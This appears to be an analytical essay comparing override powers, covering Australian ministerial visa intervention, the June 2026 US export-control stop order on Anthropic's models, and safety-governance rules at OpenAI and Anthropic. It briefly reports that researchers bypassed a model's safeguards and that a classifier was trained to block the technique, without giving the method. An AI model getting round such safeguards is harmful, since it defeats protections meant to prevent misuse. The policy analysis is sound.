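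The committee could not do this. The department did not appear to keep statistics on why ministers intervened, and a migration agent and Amnesty International disputed its figures for the requests they had made. The Parliament of Australia's chapter acknowledges that the data left some of the inquiry's central questions unanswered. The three government senators on the seven-member committee, who belonged to Ruddock's party, dismissed all the allegations. They wrote separately, in the Parliament of Australia's *Report of Government Members* (2004), that their Labor colleagues had failed to produce "a single shred of evidence" of impropriety. Their point about the lack of evidence stands, even if poor records are part of the reason for it.

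In 2018 the dispute was about Peter Dutton, then the home affairs minister, and visas for foreign au pairs. A parliamentary inquiry heard that he had intervened in tourist-visa cases 14 times, as Kassoua reported in *Peter Dutton intervened in tourist visa cases 14 times, inquiry hears*. The head of the Australian Football League was among the witnesses due to appear. The number of interventions, whether Dutton's 14 or Ruddock's hundreds, does not show that personal connections influenced the decisions.

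A commentary in *Crikey* (2018) alleged that some people waited much longer than others for a decision, but called this anecdotal. The department once published detailed statistics on requests and their outcomes, but *Crikey* found nothing comparable after 2012–13. The statements to parliament do not fill this gap, because they describe only the people who succeeded.

### *Davis v Minister for Immigration*

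Martin Davis, a British citizen, came to Australia in 1997 on a working-holiday visa and applied for a partner visa. He stayed, mistakenly believing he had become a permanent resident, and learned only in 2014 that he had no current visa. He later applied again for a partner visa and was refused, and the tribunal upheld the refusal in 2019. Davis asked the minister to intervene. An assistant director in the department decided that his circumstances were not unique or exceptional and closed the request. When Davis complained, the same official treated the complaint as a repeat request and closed that too.

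The court heard his case together with that of a Fijian woman, known as DCM20, who had lived in Australia since the early 1990s. Ministers had personally refused her requests in 1997 and 2016. Officials then rejected two more under the 2016 instructions.

In April 2023 six of the seven judges found for Davis and DCM20, without deciding whether the officials had acted unreasonably. The joint judgment of three of them relied on the word "personally". By reserving the power for the minister, parliament had also reserved the assessment of the public interest, including any final assessment against intervening. The judges considered "unique or exceptional circumstances" an approximation of the public interest. The 2016 instructions let officials close a case on that basis, which gave them an assessment that only the minister could make.

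Under the High Court's ruling, officials can still summarise cases and sort what the judges called "the wheat from the chaff". The minister can also decide in advance not to consider a whole class of requests, provided objective criteria define it. An official may therefore check whether an applicant has an Australian child, but may not close a case because the applicant's hardship seems too ordinary. The judges suggested that officials could even ask whether the minister might find the circumstances exceptional, as long as they did not substitute their own opinion.

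The applicants won a declaration that the officials had exceeded their power, but the court could not order anyone to reconsider their requests, because the minister has no duty to consider them. *Davis* limits who may refuse a request, but applicants still have no right to an answer.

### From exceptional circumstances to a list

The judgment left the government with many requests that officials had closed unlawfully or that still needed a minister's decision. In September 2025 the immigration minister, Tony Burke, decided whole classes of them at once, as the court had said a minister could. In *Negative Personal Procedural Decision (Section 351)*, Burke refused to consider undecided requests received since the judgment unless the person met one of 12 criteria set out in a companion decision. He also excluded some groups outright, including people with another visa application in progress.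 One of his reasons was that anyone affected could apply again under new instructions. For requests from before the judgment, AHC Lawyers' *Ministerial Intervention Process Update* reports a similar refusal, with some exceptions.

The new instructions replaced "unique or exceptional circumstances" with a list. The migration lawyer Nilesh Nandan sets out ten criteria in MyVisa's *The 17 September 2025 Ministerial Instruction* (2025), and an applicant who meets none of them will not get past the department. They include:

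- being the parent of an Australian child under 18;
- working in a listed skilled occupation;
- being the only available carer of an Australian with an impairment of at least 30%;
- being unable to return home because the country refuses to issue travel documents.

According to WLSQ, officials also hold back most repeat requests for two years after a minister has refused.

Ministers had handled thousands of requests a year under a vague standard for decades, and they adopted this list after a court stopped officials from applying that standard for them. The number of requests alone therefore doesn't explain the list, although Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards would predict something like it, since detailed criteria become more worthwhile as similar cases recur.

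Early figures suggest that the minister now receives fewer cases and approves a larger share of them. There were 255 referrals under section 351 and 157 interventions from July to November 2025, according to a Senate hearing transcribed in Scarr's *Senate Speech* (2026). In 2015–16, the department referred 3,459 people and ministers granted visas to 695. The recent figures cover only five months, and some of the interventions may relate to earlier referrals. Officials also told the hearing that assistant ministers make many of the decisions.

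### Hardship that no rule foresees

The main defence of the power is that binding visa rules will sometimes produce results that nobody intended. The 2016 instructions listed such results as an example of exceptional circumstances, along with serious and lasting harm to an Australian family. For example, no drafter would write a visa category for a man who spends 17 years wrongly thinking that he is a permanent resident, and a tribunal bound by the rules cannot create one. The minister can also only improve an applicant's position, so using the power mistakenly means being too generous, which is easier to defend than mistakenly using a power to deport.

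This defence is weaker for groups whose situation the government already knows about, such as the East Timorese. The department argued that blanket visa categories give permanent residence to people with weak personal claims. Deciding case by case avoids that, but it makes each person's future depend on getting a busy minister's attention, which is harder for people in detention or without a good lawyer. One witness told the Senate committee that, because initial decisions were poor, cases that should have been settled earlier were reaching the minister.

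The 2025 criteria make the process more predictable, but they exclude people the power was meant to help. One criterion covers long-term residents in poor health only if they arrived as children, so Davis would not qualify under it. Nandan, who has prepared such requests for more than 27 years, says that compelling circumstances no longer get a case referred unless they fit the list. The instructions bind the department, but section 351 itself contains no such list, so a minister could still intervene for somebody who meets none of the criteria. That person would have to reach the minister outside the official process.

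## US government control of frontier model releases in 2026

In June 2026, the US government stopped two frontier models that Anthropic had just launched, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and persuaded OpenAI to start its upcoming launch of GPT-5.6 Sol with a small group of customers. No reviewer had refused any of these releases. In Germany, Australia and US wildlife law, by contrast, an official can permit something that a reviewer has refused, and Iran's Expediency Council began in the same way.

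| Date (2026) | Event | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The president sets up voluntary government access to new models before release | None over releases |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic shuts off both for everyone | Stop order |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again | Exception to the stop order |
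| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request | Informal approval |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | End of the stop order |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | End of the restricted preview |

None of these steps overrode a safety body's veto. The closest thing to a reviewer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had not blocked any of the models. CAISI is a Commerce Department office that tests models in cooperation with their developers. Companies ordinarily decided whether to release their own models, so the letter of 12 June counts as a stop order and the later relaxations as exceptions to it.

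### A voluntary scheme

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

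Under section 3(c), nothing in the voluntary scheme authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That disclaimer applies only to section 3, which contains the scheme, and section 5 preserves departments' existing authority under other laws. An official who believed that export law already covered AI models could therefore restrict one without breaching the order's wording. Such a restriction would be harder to reconcile with the order's opening, in which the president credits American success partly to his refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

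The departments had until 1 August to design the scheme, and there was no finished process for Anthropic to follow when it released its two models on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations.

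### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Commerce threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

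The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's later tests, in which several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could do everything the report had shown Fable 5 doing. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model impossible to misuse, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release.

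Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If, as seems likely, those requests came before the letter, Commerce turned to a formal power after informal requests had failed.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Export controls normally work through published rules that list goods, destinations and buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment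 to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. A chipmaker that gets one can usually keep selling to other customers, whereas Anthropic's letter covered every foreign person.

Such a letter is also quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a congressional hearing in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore stop the models on its own, though a licence to bring them back would ordinarily have involved the other three departments. Lutnick avoided that review too, by writing further letters instead of issuing licences.

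The letter also reversed the default. The models had stayed on sale unless the government acted, but after 12 June they stayed off sale until it acted again, and nobody outside the government knew what it would take to lift the requirement. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, four Members of Congress (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Lutnick what the criteria were for lifting it, how long a decision would take and who would make it.

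### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two provisions that the letter cited.

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia.
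- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The military-intelligence provision is fairly specific. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, given reports of the models' offensive abilities, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. But a concern about Russian or Chinese intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to reach every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

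The provision on emerging technologies fits the breadth of the directive better, because "essential to national security" is an open-ended standard. But the act requires an interagency and public-notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology, and the members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler answered that "is informed" letters need no such review. That answer works reasonably well for the military-intelligence ground, but it is less convincing for the emerging-technology ground, which does not depend on the form of the letter.

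The case for acting before publishing a rule is that rules take time, and a dangerous capability could do damage in the meantime. Anthropic could restore access within a day, so a mistaken shutdown would be easier to undo than a successful cyberattack. Just Security pointed out that Commerce might have had no tool except private, one-off directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety regulation. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

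### Is using a model from abroad an export?

In ordinary use, the models' *weights*, the numerical parameters learned in training, stayed in the United States. Users abroad sent questions over the internet to Anthropic's computers and received answers. The government's case depended on treating this as an export.

Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. An engineering firm that shows secret turbine designs to a foreign employee in Ohio may therefore need a licence. The same reasoning applies to Fable 5 only if the model counts as technology and letting somebody use it counts as releasing it.

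Both steps are doubtful. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. A January 2025 rule had extended controls to model weights but not to models as such, and the Trump administration had stopped enforcing it. As for release, the Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting customers use software remotely was not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

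A reasonable reply is that people can extract a model's abilities by using it. In *distillation*, a developer asks an existing model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that foreign laboratories do this to its models. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is imperfect, since distillation may be more practical on a large scale than this kind of reverse engineering. But the danger comes from people who send enormous numbers of questions, so it would justify a limit on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

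The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating each of a model's answers as the controlled technology. If a model gave a foreign user information necessary to build a controlled item, the user would clearly have received it. This is probably the government's most promising theory, but Lutnick's letter did not rely on it. The letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not name the controlled items they might help someone build.

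Under the rules at the time, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users. The government had a stronger case about Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. Yet on 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption suggests that the main aim, whatever the legal theory, was to control who used the product, although officials may have trusted the company to supervise its staff.

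Congress was already considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this authority. Supporters of the directive could answer that Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked the federal district court in Washington to annul and block the directive. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute, and that the models and their output were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some controls under a separate sanctions law.

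Legion's legal arguments were limited because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal decisions as arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Challengers can still claim that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but they will find it hard to contest the evidence behind an "is informed" letter. A court might decide whether remote access is an export, but it would be much less likely to consider whether Fable 5 was dangerous. German courts similarly leave the economic judgement behind a ministerial permission to the minister, though in Germany the reasons are public.

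Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court had no licence requirement left to annul or block. The Maryland lawsuit over the Rice's whale ended in much the same way. Courts sometimes hear a case after the government has withdrawn a measure if officials could easily reimpose it, and Kessler's testimony in July would help Legion argue this. But the company no longer needed a ruling for practical purposes, because it could use Fable 5 again.

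Anthropic had stronger reasons to settle than to sue. It relied heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove, and had recently filed to go public. Potential investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its best models. The company complied with the directive the same evening and began negotiating.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). An annex to the letter named the partners. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, as could the foreign employees of the listed organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

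Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it had a short list of known users that officials could approve, many of them defending important infrastructure. Officials could not do that for a product with millions of anonymous customers, even though the Amazon report was about Fable 5 and not Mythos 5. The delay also harmed security, because the shutdown had taken a defensive tool away from allied countries, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

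On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. The wording implies that the risk had changed since 12 June, not that Commerce had been wrong to act or had lacked the authority.

Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also wrongly blocked harmless requests more often in ordinary programming work. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and quick notice of serious new bypasses.

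How much safety the public gained depends on how serious the original problem was, and the evidence is one-sided. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor. Kessler told Congress that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

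If both accounts are accurate, the department's testers thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate. This would be the closest a politician came to setting aside a technical judgement in this episode, and his decision would have been the more cautious one. But the testers may have evaluated the old safeguards only after the shutdown, and even strong safeguards can leave more risk than a government will accept.

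### Approval by request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day that Mythos 5 returned, after showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. This does not establish that officials approved each partner.

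The arrangement resembled the voluntary scheme that the departments were still designing under the 2 June order. OpenAI cited no legal duty to agree. It called the restriction the "strongest path" to broader availability in the following weeks, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, companies and people defending computer systems.

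Some of the caution was probably OpenAI's own. The company had concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in its internal safety rules. But it also thought that tests could not capture every way of misusing the model, and cited this as a reason for a phased release. It might have begun with a limited preview even if nobody had asked it to. The public release came 13 days later, on 9 July.

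A request is less coercive than a licence requirement, but it also leaves less for anyone to examine. Lutnick's letter cited provisions of law, which lawyers could criticise and Legion could challenge, whereas a customer excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview had no government decision to take to court. OpenAI was also responding to the request two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

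### The dispute with the Pentagon

The government had already been in a dispute with Anthropic for months. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

The designation followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department cited national security and considered a supplier unreliable if it could withhold a tool from certain operations. Anthropic believed it was setting conditions on its own product and that the department was punishing it for doing so with a label meant for security threats.

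The designation lost Anthropic business after the company had in effect vetoed certain uses of its models, and it served as a warning to other suppliers. It did not override the veto or stop a release. The Pentagon still could not use the models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and now it could not use them for anything else either. A government that has no power to override a company's decision may still be able to change it through this kind of pressure.

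The dispute led to speculation that the letter of 12 June was a second punishment. Just Security noted this speculation and added that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic when other companies had similar models. The suspicion has some support, because Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution while OpenAI received a request. Cooperation does not explain the difference very well, because Anthropic had also worked with the government before its launch.

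There are more innocent explanations. Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the bypass, whereas GPT-5.6 had not been released, so a request was enough. Anthropic had also turned down a request, if Politico's report is right. The administration restored both models within three weeks, which suggests that hurting the company was not its main aim. The government may have been less patient with Anthropic because of their history, but the evidence does not show that the security concern was a pretext.

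### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the president unveiled the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary agreement signed by six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event.

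The one-page accord commits companies that develop frontier models to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including the risk that it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

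Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It gives the government no power to approve or stop a release and gives the auditors no veto. If an auditor thought a model's safeguards were failing, that finding would go to the company's own directors. The signatories accepted that lawmakers might later turn these commitments into law.

Five days later the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and that all four report to the president and his chief of staff. The president said the group's job was to keep America ahead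 in AI and to talk to industry, consumers, religious organisations and others. His description did not include deciding which models companies may release.

The new body could still matter because its leaders hold other offices with powers over AI companies, such as starting consumer-protection investigations or affecting what the Pentagon buys. Companies would therefore have more reason to comply with their requests than the accord's wording suggests. The reporting line also gives the president control over any informal influence the leaders have, with no independent commission or court in between.

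On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the deadlines from the White House's statement. The companies agreed that by the end of December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, and would "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the White House's statement, as CNA quotes it, includes no penalty for missing a deadline.

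Neither the accord nor the December meeting made government approval mandatory, and Anthropic's promises in June were about access for testing. It is harder to establish whether officials informally cleared particular models after GPT-5.6, because a company could delay a launch or drop a customer at an official's request without announcing it. The public knows about the GPT-5.6 request because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

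### Expansion in June, retreat in July

The government's power over AI releases grew very quickly in June. Ten days after the president disclaimed any mandatory licensing, Commerce imposed a licence requirement under export law. It had previously used such requirements against particular buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but this one covered ordinary use of a commercial service. The control was aimed at foreigners but ended up determining whether Americans could use the product, partly because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of export law as unprecedented.

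By the measures used for the other powers, the directive extended the subjects and function of export control, and arguably its grounds. The expansion consisted of only one letter and one disclosed request, which is little evidence of more frequent use. BIS was also not restricting everything it could. By July, it had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global.

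The government withdrew these controls almost as quickly as it had imposed them. The stop order lasted 18 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than two weeks. In July Kessler described the voluntary order of 2 June as the current framework, and in September the administration chose auditors hired by the companies over a licensing system. If officials had wanted permanent control over releases, they had a good opportunity in June, when Anthropic's models were offline and OpenAI was cooperating, but they did not use it.

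The government may have pulled back for several reasons. The shutdown harmed American companies and allied governments, the legal theory was weak, a customer had sued, and members of both parties were asking questions. The administration also saw itself as an opponent of AI regulation. Alternatively, Commerce may have got what it wanted, a better filter and earlier access to new models. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, and more than one may be.

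The government withdrew the restriction but still claimed the power to impose one. Lutnick justified the withdrawal by saying that the risk had fallen, and Kessler reminded other companies that BIS could act again. At the same hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Commerce could meet that objection and still keep the power. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control specifying which technical capabilities concern it, so that developers would know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

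## Who can overrule a safety objection inside an AI company

The Commerce Department kept Anthropic's models under a licence requirement for 18 days in June 2026. Before and after that, American companies decided for themselves when to release their frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on how they decide, including who assesses a model's dangers and who can release it anyway.

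### From evaluation to release at OpenAI

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

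A new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper research first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, what protections exist, how well they work and how much risk remains.
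4. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the protections further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The SAG can object to a decision but cannot veto it. The chief executive can reject the SAG's advice or decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Germany's Monopolies Commission also gives advice that the minister can reject, but it is independent of the minister and publishes its opinion.

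Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive can release a model at the High level only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard is open to interpretation, and the chief executive, who wants to know whether the launch can go ahead, is also the person who applies it. A chief executive who disagrees with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) therefore doesn't need an exception to the rule, and can simply conclude that the safeguards are good enough and accept the remaining risk.

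There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. If the SAG could block a launch by never finishing its review, it could veto the launch without having to defend its decision. With a single decision-maker, the board also knows whom to hold responsible.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for the decision, and to describe the safeguards if a model is above the High threshold. It can redact or summarise what it publishes, and it does not promise to publish the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. Employees can ask for a summary of that recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. Staff might therefore know about an overruled objection that is never made public.

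OpenAI may recently have dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This would not change the SAG's formal role, but the SAG depends on the evidence such teams produce.

### What the attorneys general secured

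In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) overseen by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that strengthened the board's safety committee.

The signed agreement released by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. It also makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit instead of the company. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it.

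The agreement lets the committee order a stop, but not release a model that the chief executive has held back. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions in the agreements and considers the most important to be the duty to put the mission first.

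The committee is less independent than its place in the nonprofit suggests. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. Apart from him, the two boards had the same members at the time of the restructuring. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but this is a weak check if the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's directors may also be cautious because an earlier board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

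### Anthropic's executives, board and trust

Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to the latest, version 3.3, in May 2026. Under version 2, staff tested models against capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed stronger protections. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision together.

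Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these reports assess both the overall risk and the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk Anthropic's models add to what other companies have already created. They also give the company's reasons for continuing. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. The Trust, whose members are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose some of the company's directors.

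When management relies on marginal risk to justify a decision, the Trust must approve it and can therefore block it, which OpenAI's SAG can never do. If executives instead conclude that a model is safe enough regardless of what competitors have released, they don't need this particular approval.

Anthropic has since given the Trust more ways to check that reasoning. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Under the White House accord of September 2026, by comparison, companies hire their own auditors. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Since February, employees have had more ways to report suspected breaches of the policy, including a way to ask informally whether something counts as a violation.

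### Exceptions for emergencies and rivals

Both companies have written exceptions into their policies, and these have changed in character over time.

| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments |
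| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | A model needs stronger protections that are not ready | Use interim measures | Bring the risk down to "acceptable levels" |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements for that capability | Stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | The decision rests partly on marginal risk | Continue developing and releasing models | Get approval from the board and the Trust |

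The 2023 exception was meant for a situation that might never arise, and Anthropic could not use it without consulting a government. The interim clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dealt with late protections, a much more ordinary problem. Releases by rivals are also ordinary in a competitive industry. The exceptions have therefore moved from emergencies towards normal business conditions, and from government consultation towards approval within the company's own structure.

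OpenAI's clause has several conditions of its own. The company must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and share information showing that its safeguards are still better than the rival's. OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its safeguards can prevent less of the harm once another developer has released an unprotected model.

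That is often true, but the argument can mislead when several companies use it. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a disaster each year and every additional one adds 0.3 percentage points. Each new company can correctly describe its own contribution as small, but after four more releases the annual chance is 3.2%. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits this problem, though a company using the clause can still move most of the way to the level of the least careful developer.

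OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its plans for GPT-6 Astra. It argued instead that the model's safeguards were sufficient.

### Overriding a rule and rewriting it

Anthropic's most important change, in version 3.0 of its policy, was to drop a pledge rather than add an exception. Its earlier policy implied that the company would pause training if its models became more powerful than its protections could handle. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company achieves little, and may do harm, if less careful ones carry on.

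Anthropic rewrote the policy, which removed the pledge for every later model. If it had kept the pledge and overridden it for one model, somebody would have had to justify that decision, and the next model would have faced the same rule. A count of overrides would not include the rewrite, because there is no longer a pledge to override.

Anthropic at least announced the new version publicly, with a date and reasons, whereas an executive could overrule a colleague in a private meeting. In April 2026 the company also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This did not commit it to pausing, so nobody can hold it to doing so. It has since slowed down at least once. According to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models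 by six weeks and said that the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

In government, an official who can override a rule usually cannot rewrite it. Germany's economics minister can permit one hospital merger, but only parliament could exempt hospital mergers as a group. At OpenAI, the SAG makes recommendations on both releases and changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides. An executive who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore either interpret it generously or change it, subject to the board in both cases.

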